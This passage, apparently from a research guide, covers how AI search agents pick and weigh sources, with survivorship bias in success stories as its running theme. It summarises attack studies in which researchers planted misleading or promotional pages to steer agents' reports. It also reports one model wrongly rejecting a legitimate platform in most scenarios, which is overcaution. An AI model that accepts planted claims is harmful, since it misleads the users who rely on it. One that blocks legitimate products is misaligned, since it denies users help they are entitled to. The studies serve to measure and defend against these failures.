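Part of the pool is user-generated content, and the share varies by product. Zhang and colleagues traced 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations to such pages. On the same questions, only 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations were to such pages. The questions came from topics where community advice is common, so the shares for everyday questions may well be lower.

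The agents also kept returning to the same few pages. One open agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products, and Gemini Deep Research cited a single video about canceling an internet service 19 times. Rephrasing a question therefore doesn't necessarily produce new evidence, since several searches can lead to the same enthusiastic thread.

An AI system may also select among the comments within a thread. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search of its own discussions. They took 10,000 questions from posts in 20 advice communities and submitted each one three times. The typical selected comment had more votes than 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the typical unselected comment. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but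 only 0.5% of those selected. Selected comments appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest.

The system favored formal, directive comments over accounts of personal experience, and then removed most signs of personal experience from the comments it did use. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the comments it quoted and 0.06% of its answers. A comment from someone who returns to an enthusiastic thread months later to say that she quit is probably the kind this system leaves out. But Goyal and colleagues didn't classify comments as successes or failures, so it's unknown how many reports of failure were lost.

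General-purpose models may miss the thread altogether. When Goyal and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 1,000 of the questions, only 18 of 4,932 citations were to Reddit, and far more were to government and medical websites. Citing Reddit so rarely reduces the risk of relying on a few popular comments, but it also removes one of the places where people describe how something went wrong.

New or obscure products pose a different problem because a search may find little or no reliable material about them. Researchers call such a topic a data void. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) added one page of their own to each of 56 data voids and then asked three web-searching models about the topics. The page appeared in 31% of responses. Only 26.8% of the responses that used or cited it carried a warning, and asking in a skeptical tone made little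 difference.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, measured how easily new claims get into the answers of ten AI search products. They published articles about a concept they had made up, and eight of the products cited the articles within a week. From the day a product first cited the articles, 62.9% of its answers cited them, compared with 18.8% for a topic that people were already discussing online. Existing discussion seems to make new claims less likely to be cited, though the comparison covers only a few topics and excludes products that never cited the articles.

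Some people exploit data voids by planting false pages, but a void can mislead an agent even if everyone is honest. When a company launches a course, the only pages about it may be the company's own and reviews by its first enthusiastic customers, because the customers who will give up in the sixth month haven't done so yet.

### A procedure for finding the failures

Researchers have tested some parts of the following procedure, but not the whole. The other parts are proposals based on how the bias arises.

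The agent should settle its list of candidate sources before it opens any page. It can write a set of queries from the question alone, run them all, merge the results and save them. That way an early result can't influence later queries. Repeating the searches helps, because the same question often brings up different sources. In the larger communities, Reddit Answers used an identical set of sources in only 42% of repeat comparisons. A second search product may help more, since Liu and colleagues found little overlap between the websites that different products cited most.

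If the list has 60 pages and the agent can read 20, picking those 20 at random would usually let it estimate the share of favorable pages on the list to within about 18 percentage points. The agent can also open other pages that look useful, as long as it leaves them out of this estimate. It should record the pages it couldn't open, because the estimate's range has to widen to account for them.

The agent should search directly for failures in some of its first queries. People who leave a multi-level marketing company may not use the word "failure", so the agent should try the words they would use, such as "quit", "refund", "unsold stock" and "credit card debt". It could search for customers who switched to a competitor if the subject is a software product, or for closures and bankruptcies if it is a type of business.

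The assistant needs to reserve some effort for these searches, or it may use it all on the first good story. The method of Zhou and colleagues generates up to five directions, explores each in a separate branch and compares the evidence before choosing an answer. On a subset of BrowseComp, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7% to 60.0%. Running five ordinary searches and taking a majority vote reached 56.7%, so searching more than once accounted for much of the gain. For the side business, one branch could look for people who profited, another for people who quit, and a third for records of everyone who joined.

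Telling an agent to look for contrary evidence is less reliable. In Xiao and Yu's experiment with wrong suggestions, this instruction raised accuracy by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30 points for GLM-5. MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary documents more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. Developers should test the instruction on the model they plan to use.

Searching for failures creates its own selection effect. An agent that ran ten searches for people who quit and two for people who profited could make almost any business look hopeless. Stories from these searches can show how people fail and where they gather, but the agent shouldn't use the number of stories to estimate a success rate.

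To estimate a success rate, the agent needs a list of people recorded when they started, before anyone knew how they would do. A trial registry can list medical trials whose results were never published, and a company register can include businesses that have since closed. An archived copy of a vendor's customer page from three years ago shows who was using the product then, and the agent can check how many still use it. For the side business, the best source would be an income statement that counts every participant, but few companies publish one.

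Sometimes the agent can put together a list itself. Suppose it finds an old forum thread in which 40 new sellers introduced themselves in January. By December, 6 had reported a profit, 10 had reported a loss or quit without making a profit, and 24 had stopped posting. The success rate in this group is between 15% (6 of 40) and 75% (30 of 40). If the silent sellers did no better than the others, the rate is at most 37.5% (6 of 16). The sellers joined the thread before they knew whether they would succeed, though people who introduce themselves on a forum may be unusually keen.

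The agent also needs a stopping rule, chosen before it sees any results. The rule can depend on how much the agent has searched and what kind of evidence it has found, but not on whether the evidence is favorable. For example, it could stop after 12 searches in each branch, or as soon as it finds a list of starters with outcomes for at least 80% of them.

Software should enforce this rule where possible. In experiments with small models, *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that stating a stopping rule in the prompt worked less well than enforcing it. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tended to write its report once it had one defensible explanation. An external program twice made it keep searching, and in one of these runs the agent still kept its original answer.

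If the search for failures finds nothing, the agent should consider whether failures would have been visible by now. A product that has been on sale for three months may have no former customers to find. If a company has had tens of thousands of sellers over ten years and its forum has no posts from people who quit, the more likely explanation is that moderators delete those posts or that people who quit write elsewhere.

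## Weighing forum posts, vendor claims and independent studies

By the end of its search, the agent may have a forum thread, a page from the vendor and, with luck, an independent study. It then has to decide how much weight to give each. Researchers usually study this decision by giving a language model sources that contradict each other and recording which source's answer it gives.

### What makes a source persuasive to a model

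In an early experiment with real web pages, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. They showed a model one paragraph arguing yes and one arguing no, told it to use only that text, and repeated this with many pairs. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairs in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. They tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

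A paragraph's win rate depended mainly on how closely it matched the question. Adding a line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, while adding scientific references or using a neutral tone made no difference or lowered it. GPT-4 was a partial exception, because its answers did not correlate strongly with the measured match. A model's ratings of how convincing paragraphs were did not predict which ones it would follow.

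Wan and colleagues did not tell the models who had published each paragraph, but *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested the effect of naming the source. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, product or organization that disagreed on one detail, such as a nationality. One table might be attributed to a government agency and the other to a social media user. All the sources were invented, so no model could rely on what it had learned about a real newspaper. They measured how much the source names changed the probability of each answer, using 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders.

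Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Favoring accounts with more followers could mislead the would-be seller, since a company's most successful recruiters probably have the largest audiences.

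Repetition could reverse this ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice against a government agency's table, the models' answers shifted by an average of 30.0 percentage points. The shift was 33.9 points when the two copies came from different users, but only 6.2 points when both users were named above a single copy. The models therefore responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model reduced the problem further.

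The name of a website also influences agents that run real searches. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agent models 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and scholarly papers. They looked at pairs of results where one met one fewer of the user's requirements and the agent selected exactly one of the two. Agents typically selected the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a website the model favored and the better result came from one it disfavored. When the websites were reversed, the figure was 2%. Changing only the website label changed what agents selected, and supplying missing information about the items reduced the effect, so the models seem to use the label partly as a substitute for details they lack.

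A preference for established sources does not reliably keep weak ones out of reports. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that conversational agents tend to cite the more prominent websites in their search results. But in the three open research agents that Zhang and colleagues studied, user-generated content made up 16.9–18.9% of citations, nearly the same share as in the pages the agents retrieved.

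### One misleading document can be enough

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave 100 tasks to two complete open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. They placed documents supporting a specific false conclusion among the search results. They counted a report as adopting the conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it.

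No report adopted the false conclusion when these documents were absent. With one document present, an average of 54.7% of reports adopted it. The share was 59.5% with two and 61.0% with three, and it did not rise further with four or five.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the documents' format and the apparent authority of the institution behind them, using up to three documents per task. They repeated these tests on Gemini Deep Research.

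| Documents | Adoption, open agents | Adoption, Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog, high authority | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high authority | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high authority | 37.5% | 28% |
| Paper, medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low authority | 46.2% | 8% |

Format mattered more than authority in the open agents, while authority mattered more in Gemini. Blogs influenced both more easily than news articles did, which is hard to justify on grounds of reliability. A vendor may benefit from the preference for papers by presenting its customer results as a white paper with an abstract and a sample size.

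Timing had the largest effect. Adoption averaged 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search and 44.2% during later searches, but 85.5% at the end of the last search. An agent that finds a document just before writing its report does no further research that could turn up contrary evidence. If it finds an impressive case study in its last search, it should therefore search once more before using it.

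The models could recognize these documents as misleading when that was their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models, including the three that ran the agents, had each checked it with a search engine and judged it misleading. The agents still adopted the documents' conclusions, so an agent that can check a source may not do so during a long task.

On DeerFlow, adoption was 60–76% with no defense. An instruction to verify important claims reduced it to 37–57%, depending on the model, and a second agent that checked the finished report reduced it to 20–58%. Using both gave 15–62%, and for one model the combination was worse than either defense alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the misleading documents again and accept them.

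### Resisting false promotion and rejecting real products

How easily promotional pages persuade an agent depends heavily on its model. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with the SearchGEO framework. The models answered 44 requests for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and some of the search results falsely promoted a particular product or service. Across 264 such cases per model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the promoted product, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini-3-Flash did so in 31.4%. In 572 runs without the promotional pages, no model recommended any of these products.

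Promotional pages also succeeded more often when later ones cited earlier ones, even though a page that only cites another adds no evidence of its own. On average across the models, such chains succeeded in 37.2% of cases, compared with 24.8% for three sources that agreed and 14.2% for a single source that looked authoritative.

A longer set of instructions, including one that required two or three independent sources, lowered the endorsement rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini-3-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. The reduction is useful, but to follow that instruction, the model must identify which sources are independent.

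A model can also have a low endorsement rate because it rejects too much. Chen and colleagues asked two of the most resistant models about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real platform for AI assistants, in ten scenarios with ordinary search results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected the platform or its add-ons in eight scenarios and gave no useful answers, while GPT-5.4-mini gave a useful answer every time. When the search results promoted an invented add-on, Claude rejected it and GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten scenarios.

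GPT-5.4-mini searched an average of only 1.4 times per case in the main test, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on knowledge from its training. That would explain why it did well on familiar kinds of product and badly on new ones. Claude's rejections may not be a general pattern. It rejected nothing legitimate in three scenarios about another assistant platform and eight about ordinary developer tools, but these tests are too small to settle the matter.

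The OpenClaw results illustrate blanket scepticism, where an agent lowers its trust in good and bad evidence alike. An agent that called every product unproven would have scored perfectly on the 264 promotional cases but would not have helped anyone choose a product.

### Why the experiments disagree about repetition

Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a weak source strongly influenced all the models they tested. Chen and colleagues found that repeating one source had almost no effect, but that adding different sources had an effect. In that test, which they ran only on Gemini-3-Flash, the promoted product received an endorsement in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two different sources that agreed and 77% with three. Zhu and colleagues found that documents beyond the first made little difference to the open agents.

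Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) explain much of this disagreement in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* by varying how claims are repeated. They showed four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
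|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three different wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The disagreement comes partly from differences between the models. Copies from a single outlet made phi4 more likely to accept a claim but had no significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which responded to different wordings instead. Gemini-3-Flash behaved similarly in Chen and colleagues' test. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after one report, so further reports could hardly change its answers.

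How the question is posed also matters. Schuster and colleagues made a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, choose between two competing answers and measured probabilities. They found that a repeated table from one source beat a single table from a better one. Metales and colleagues let the same model reject claims, and it accepted none of those presented in three copies from one outlet. Repetition can lead a model to favor a statement over a competing one without making the model accept it as true.

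The extra documents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment came from different invented institutions but repeated the same figures. In the open agents, one document produced most of the effect. Gemini Deep Research's adoption rate was lower with one document, at 27%, and rose to 54% with three.

Together, the experiments suggest that models differ in what they treat as confirmation, and that the Gemini models respond most to reports that appear to come from different people. That appearance is a poor test of independence, because in all these experiments the same researchers had arranged for the reports to agree. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) similarly warns that a model's sensitivity to cues about its sources does not show that its judgments are correct.

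### From false pages to true stories

In the tests of false claims, the right response was to reject the misleading page. A success story is usually true, so an agent that checks it will usually confirm it and learn nothing about the people who failed. The rates at which agents adopted false conclusions therefore don't measure how often they draw wrong conclusions from true but selected stories, and the defenses may work less well against such stories.

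The cues that persuade models of false claims probably also persuade them of true ones. Metales and colleagues also tested true claims about invented people, and the models accepted them at nearly the same rates as false ones. Copies and varied wordings had similar effects on true and false claims. Six true stories in six different voices would likely also persuade many models, though this experiment didn't test stories that had survived a selection.

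The closest evidence on truthful material comes from *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026). When shown truthful posts, 12 of the 14 models tested accepted conclusions that no single post established, and did so more than 65% of the time. Acceptance stayed above 50% when several agents voted or another model reviewed the same evidence, so a second opinion helps little if it rests on the same selection of posts. However, those posts were chosen to mislead, whereas a forum can become lopsided without anyone planning it.

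How much a true story should count depends on how it reached the reader. Suppose a would-be seller is trying to work out whether half of all sellers make a profit or one in ten does. Statisticians weigh a report with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable that report would be under each possibility.

If she picks a seller at random, he is five times as likely to have made a profit in the optimistic case, where half of all sellers do, as in the pessimistic case, where 10% do. On a forum with a reporting ratio of 20, 95% of posts would describe a profit in the optimistic case and 69% in the pessimistic one, so a post is only 1.4 times as likely to describe a profit in the optimistic case. A vendor with enough profitable sellers to fill its testimonial page would publish only successes in both cases, so its testimonials don't help her tell which case is true.

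| Where the report comes from | A success favors "half" by | A failure favors "one in ten" by |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen seller | 5 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Forum with a reporting ratio of 20 | 1.4 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 |
| Vendor's testimonial page | 1 to 1 | No failures appear |

On this forum, one report of failure outweighs five reports of success. An agent would miss this if it counted every post equally or ignored the forum because its users are anonymous.

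### Four questions to ask about each source

Some tools grade a source by its type. The rubric in *Verified Misguidance* (2026) gives peer-reviewed research on education five points, forums and wikis three, and personal blogs two. Source type is a reasonable starting point for judging accuracy, but it does not show whether the source could have included failures. A journal article based on interviews with successful founders may contain none. The forum thread where 40 new sellers introduced themselves in January would score lower, but it includes people who later failed.

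One proposal is for the agent to ask, for each source, what the writer gains, whether the writer could have observed failures and would have published them, and whether the report shares an origin with others. When the agent can't find an answer, it should record "unknown" and widen the range of possible success rates rather than discard the source.

#### What does the writer gain?

The writer of a success story may gain a sale, a commission, a new recruit or admiration from it. The agent should look for referral links, discount codes, sponsorship notices and the writer's job. A financial interest doesn't make a story false, but it usually raises the reporting ratio. It can also make an admission more credible when the admission goes against that interest, as when a company discloses that most of its sellers earned nothing.

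A page may have a commercial purpose even if it isn't on the vendor's own website. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) classified the pages that AI search engines cited when answering questions about brands. Only 2.9% were on the brand's own website, but 75.2% were on other companies' commercial sites, including those of competitors. Vendors can also prompt news coverage and reviews. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found that AI search engines strongly favor third-party coverage and advised companies to invest in public relations to get more of it. The agent should therefore check who prompted an article as well as who published it.

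#### Could the writer have observed failures?

A seller on a forum knows her own result and perhaps those of a few friends. A trainer sees the students who keep coming to class and may never learn what happened to those who left. A vendor can know more because it has records of cancellations and refunds. A researcher who listed participants at the start can look for all of them later.

The agent should also note how long each writer had used the method when they wrote about it, and compare this with how long failures usually take to appear.

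#### Would the writer have published one?

The agent can imagine how a source would look if the method had failed most people. A vendor's testimonial page would probably look the same, so it provides almost no information about the success rate. A regulator's report that counts every participant would look very different.

A source's record is the best available evidence of whether it would report a failure. A favorable review counts for more if the reviewer has published harsh reviews of similar products. On a forum, the agent can check the moderation rules and look for complaints that stayed up. For a study, it can check whether the researchers publicly registered their plan before they knew the result.

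#### Do the reports share an origin?

Journalists who follow the two-source rule count independent sources, not publications. This matters because copying is common. In a sample of 200,000 English-language news articles, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. They examined 150 of the linked pairs and judged that 123 had a common source, most often a news agency or a shared owner, and sometimes a press release.

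Software that compares wording finds only some of these copies. One such detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that three language models had rewritten. A second method, which compared the names, numbers and quotations in each article, caught 81–91% of the language models' rewrites but only 17% of the articles that journalists had produced from a shared source, because journalists tend to add details. The agent therefore needs to trace important figures and anecdotes back to the earliest page it can find, and group the pages that share an origin.

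*Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that treats two reports as corroborating each other only if their chains of sources are separate. Its tests excluded books that shared authors with the book being examined. AI agents need the same scrutiny because, as *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, three agents that use the same model family or draw on the same documents may provide much less independent information than their number suggests.

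Removing duplicates seems safer than labeling them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a note that its reports shared one source, it rejected every claim, true or false, even though it had accepted 64% of the false claims when given a single report without a note. In a simulation, Metales and colleagues instead showed each model one report from every group of copies. Acceptance of false claims that had spread by copying fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

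Reports from separate sources can still have passed through the same filter. Ten customers who have never met may each write an honest testimonial, but if the vendor picked them, all ten reflect its selection. The agent should record the shared filter along with any shared text.

### A forum thread, a case study and a trial

Suppose the would-be seller has joined the company and is considering an online sales course. The agent finds a forum thread about the course, a case study on the vendor's website and a trial by a university.

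The thread has 14 comments. Five repeat the claim that the course doubles sales, which the agent traces to the vendor's launch video, so they add no new evidence. Three contain links that pay the commenter a commission. The other six are from buyers with no visible financial interest. Four of them made a profit after taking the course and two did not.

Each of these six buyers could see only one outcome, and those who lost money may have been less likely to post. With a reporting ratio of 20, four successes and two failures would favor a profit rate of one in ten over a rate of one half by about 12 to 1. With a ratio of 5, the same comments would favor one half by 2 to 1. The agent needs some idea of the reporting ratio to tell which rate the thread supports, so it should look at how the forum treats complaints. It can use the commission-paid comments for practical details, such as how many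 hours the course takes, but not to estimate the profit rate.

The case study is about a customer who tripled her income in six months. The vendor gains a sale if readers believe the story. It could have observed failures, since it knows who asked for a refund, but it is unlikely to have published any. The agent also finds a trade magazine interview and an award announcement about the same customer with the same figures, so it counts all three as one report. The report shows that tripling one's income is possible and may reveal conditions that helped, such as the 3,000 followers she had before the course, but it is almost no evidence of how the typical buyer does.

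The vendor could publish much better evidence by reporting the results of everyone who bought the course in January, including those who asked for refunds. The agent should give such results serious weight despite the vendor's financial interest. The agent could then check whether January was a typical month and whether the vendor had committed to publishing the figures before seeing them.

The university recruited 2,000 new sellers for the trial and randomly offered the course to half of them. The researchers had a complete list of participants at the start, so they could look for those who failed. They traced 800 of the 1,000 people in the course group, of whom 300 (37.5%) made a profit. In the comparison group, they traced 900 of the 1,000, of whom 240 (26.7%) made a profit. The researchers can publish whatever the result, although they may find it easier to publish a positive one. The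 agent should also check who paid for the study.

The course appears to raise the chance of a profit by about 11 percentage points, but survivorship bias can affect a trial too. If none of the missing people made a profit, the difference is only 6 points (30% against 24%). In the worst case for the course, all the missing buyers failed and all the missing people in the comparison group succeeded, and buyers were 4 points less likely to profit. In the best case, the reverse happened and buyers were 26 points more likely to profit. This range leaves out sampling error, but it is still far more informative than the thread or the case study, because the agent has a count of the missing people.

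The agent should also check whether the trial was registered before its results came in, and look for other registered trials of the course whose results were never published. If the 11-point gain appears in the university's press release, three news stories and the vendor's website, the agent still has evidence from only one trial.

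## Checking numbers that cannot be traced

The university's trial reported how many people took part, how many went missing and how each group did, so the agent could recalculate the result. Vendors often publish only a single figure. Suppose the would-be seller is also considering an app that plans her deliveries, and the vendor claims on its website that "customers save 40%". Even if this is true, the agent can't yet tell her how much she would save.

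### What "customers save 40%" leaves out

It isn't clear what the app's customers save 40% of. It might be fuel, or the time they used to spend planning routes. Window makers' savings claims have had the same problem. JLC's *FTC Warns Window Companies About Energy-Efficiency Claims* explains that heating and cooling may account for less than half of a household's energy bill. If they account for 45%, cutting them by 40% takes only 18% off the whole bill.

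It is also unclear what the vendor compared these customers with. If it compared their fuel costs before and after they bought the app, a fall in fuel prices would look like a saving from the app. The period the figure covers matters too, because a figure from the first month may leave out a subscription fee that starts in the fourth.

The agent should also find out who measured the saving, and for how many customers. Invoices are better evidence than customers' guesses in a survey, and 1,200 customers are a much stronger basis than 12. But the figure can change most when the customers the vendor left out are counted. Suppose 1,000 people bought the app, 800 gave up on it, and the vendor reported an average saving of 40% among the 200 who still use it. If those who gave up saved nothing, the average saving across all buyers is 8%.

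An "up to" figure may describe only the vendor's best customer, who could stand out by luck alone if the vendor has a thousand customers. Yet an FTC-commissioned study of window advertisements that promised savings of "up to 47%" indicated that many consumers were likely to expect the full amount. An agent that shortens "up to 40%" to "40%" in its notes makes the claim more misleading by hiding that the figure is a maximum.

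Finally, the agent should try to open the original source. A blog post may take a savings figure from a market report, which cites a white paper that the vendor has since deleted. In that case, the agent should record the earliest source in the chain that it could open and note that it doesn't know who measured the saving.

A figure can also lose its source inside the agent's system, when one model passes notes to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes an automated test that can catch this. For each sentence a model writes, the test collects every supporting passage from the notes the model received. It then removes the passages without a citation and checks whether the rest still support the sentence. This would catch a figure supported only by uncited notes, but not a wrong figure that has a citation.

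### False, inconsistent or impossible to verify

The agent needs three verdicts for figures it can't accept. A figure is false if better evidence contradicts it. It is inconsistent if it and other numbers in the same source can't all be right, though the error may be in one of the others. It is unverifiable if the agent can't find enough evidence either way.

For example, Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. According to the FTC's complaint, the detector was only 53% accurate in independent testing on general-purpose content. An agent that found this test could call the claim false for that kind of content.

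A number can be impossible to verify without being false, and the two judgments should be kept separate. Kelley Drye's *Window Maker Agrees to Settlement Over Energy Savings Claims* describes Great Lakes Window's promise that buyers would save at least 40% of their energy costs in the first year or receive the difference. Washington's attorney general alleged that the company had no reasonable basis for the figure and that homeowners typically saved far less. The first allegation, if true, would make the figure unsupported, but only the second would make it wrong.

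Automated fact-checkers differ in how they treat a claim when a search finds nothing. *LLMpedia* (2026) tells its checking model never to call a claim refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. A checker without that rule would overcount false claims, according to the paper. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) counts a claim as refuted if a thorough search finds nothing to support it.

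The second rule makes some sense for claims about scientific consensus, because a real consensus should leave plenty of published evidence, but it doesn't suit a vendor's figure. The customer records behind the 40% are probably private, so a search would find nothing whether the figure was right or wrong. However, the vendor should have those records. The FTC's final order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for claims about its detectors when it makes them. An agent can reasonably leave out a figure whose publisher offers no such evidence, without calling it false.

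Models and software both confuse "refutes" with "not enough information". In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), about 30% of the sampled errors on a set of climate claims involved this mix-up. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined a system that seemed too reluctant to refute claims. Part of the reason was that the model had refuted claims and a rule in the software had then changed the verdict to "not enough information". An agent's log should therefore keep the model's own verdict as well as the final one.

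### Checking the arithmetic

An inconsistency is often the easiest fault to prove, because the agent may need only the page itself. Suppose a vendor reports that 92% of the 30 customers in a pilot were satisfied. This is impossible, since 27 out of 30 is 90% and 28 out of 30 is 93%.

Psychologists have automated checks like this. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that a program called statcheck recalculated roughly 250,000 p-values, a standard measure of statistical significance, and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers it examined. Another test, GRIM, flags averages that are impossible given the sample size.

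Confidence intervals are also easy to check. Suppose an analyst studies 2,400 customer accounts and reports that a company keeps 75% of its customers, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard formula gives

$$0.75\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{2400}}\approx0.75\pm0.017$$

The interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of 3.5 percentage points. The reported interval is 0.06 points wide, which is 58 times too narrow and would require about 8 million accounts.

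The agent should flag only large discrepancies, because a careful analyst may have good reasons for a somewhat wider or narrower interval. To check the interval around an average, such as a 40% saving, the agent also needs to know how much savings vary between customers, because the interval's width depends on that variation.

A figure can pass this check and still be wrong. If the analyst included only accounts that had already lasted a year, an interval of 73.3% to 76.7% would be arithmetically correct, but the retention rate would still be subject to survivorship bias.

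### Four sources and an impossible statistic

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether language models notice that interval when combining several sources. Each trial showed a model a workplace chat in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party estimated the same number. The model acted as the team's AI assistant and had to give one estimate. The chats covered customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign, and the share of a county's residents who had a disease.

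Pradhan and Goley wrote the analyst's message in six ways. In one version of the experiment, they asked the models to choose the most credible source instead of estimating a number. The table shows how often the models chose the analyst when the analyst disagreed with everyone else.

| Analyst's message | Example from the retention chat | Chose the analyst (range across six models) |
|---|---|---|
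| Bare claim | A retention rate from the analyst's own model | 7–36% |
| Plausible method, no statistics | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts | 62–98% |
| Plausible method, valid statistics | The same, with an interval of 72–78% | 78–100% |
| Plausible method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% | 76–100% |
| Unsuitable method, no statistics | Technical terms that don't fit the task | 16–64% |
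| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same terms and a measure of fit | 26–78% |

The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. All six usually trusted a method less when it didn't fit the task, although OLMo still chose the analyst in most of those trials. None treated impossible statistics as a serious problem.

The main experiment measured how far the analyst's number pulled each model's estimate. If $a$ is the analyst's number, $c$ is the average of the other sources and $\hat y$ is the model's answer, the source preference index is

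$$\text{SPI}=\frac{\hat y-c}{a-c}$$

Suppose the others put retention at 82% on average and the analyst puts it at 49%. A model that answers 55% has moved 27 of the 33 points toward the analyst's figure, so its index is 0.82. The index would be 0 for an answer of 82% and 1 for an answer of 49%.

When the analyst was alone, describing a plausible method moved the average estimate well toward the analyst's number, and adding valid statistics moved it further. Adding impossible statistics instead had about 74% of the effect of adding valid ones. The average index was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones for Opus 4.5, and 0.58 and 0.48 for GPT-5.4. It is reasonable to give weight to a good method, but statistics that contradict the method should add no weight.

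#### Differences between the three topics

Pradhan and Goley also showed the models only the analyst's claim and asked them to check it for statistical problems. The next table compares how often a model named the specific flaw with the analyst's share of influence on the answers in the chats. A share of 25% would mean all four sources had equal influence. The shares are averages across the six models. In each case, the analyst described a plausible method.

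| Topic | Named the flaw in the claim alone | Share with no statistics | Share with valid statistics | Share with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 95–100% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Advertising returns | 0–23% | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Disease prevalence | 20–97% | 65% | 74% | 79% |

In the retention chats, the impossible interval influenced the models only slightly more than giving no statistics, and it had no added influence on Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5. So the models partly discounted the interval when its flaw was obvious.

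Spotting the advertising flaw requires specialist knowledge. The analyst compared 14 regions, which can be split into two groups of seven in 3,432 ways. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.0003, but the analyst reported 0.00003. The models rarely noticed the error even when they saw the claim alone, so their answers in the chats reflect a lack of ability more than a failure to use it.

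The disease chats are the strongest evidence for the paper's main conclusion. All the models except GPT-5.4 usually recognized the flaw when they saw it in isolation, yet the false statistic gave the analyst slightly more influence than the valid one did. But "impossible" is a strong word for the false statistic. The analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between two measures of disease, while Pradhan and Goley put the limit for such noisy data at about 0.75. They also cite published correlations of up to about 0.87, so that limit can't be strict.

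#### Noticing the problem and following the source anyway

Five of the models produced reasoning that Pradhan and Goley could examine. In the retention chats, Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 15% of cases but still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those. Sonnet 4.5 questioned it in 29% and endorsed the analyst in 48% of those. In the other two topics, no model questioned the statistics in more than about 6% of cases.

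In one trace, Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the analyst's figure as "the most methodologically rigorous" and gave exactly the analyst's 75% as its own estimate. Another model classified these traces, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with it on 81 about whether the trace contained doubts about the analyst. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the pattern is clear. In the four models where the researchers could turn step-by-step reasoning on or off, the problem persisted either way.

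When one or more sources in a chat disclosed a stake in the answer, the index shifted by an average of only 0.018. Describing a plausible method with valid statistics, instead of making a bare claim, shifted it by 0.445. Mentioning an important meeting in the senior colleague's message had no average effect.

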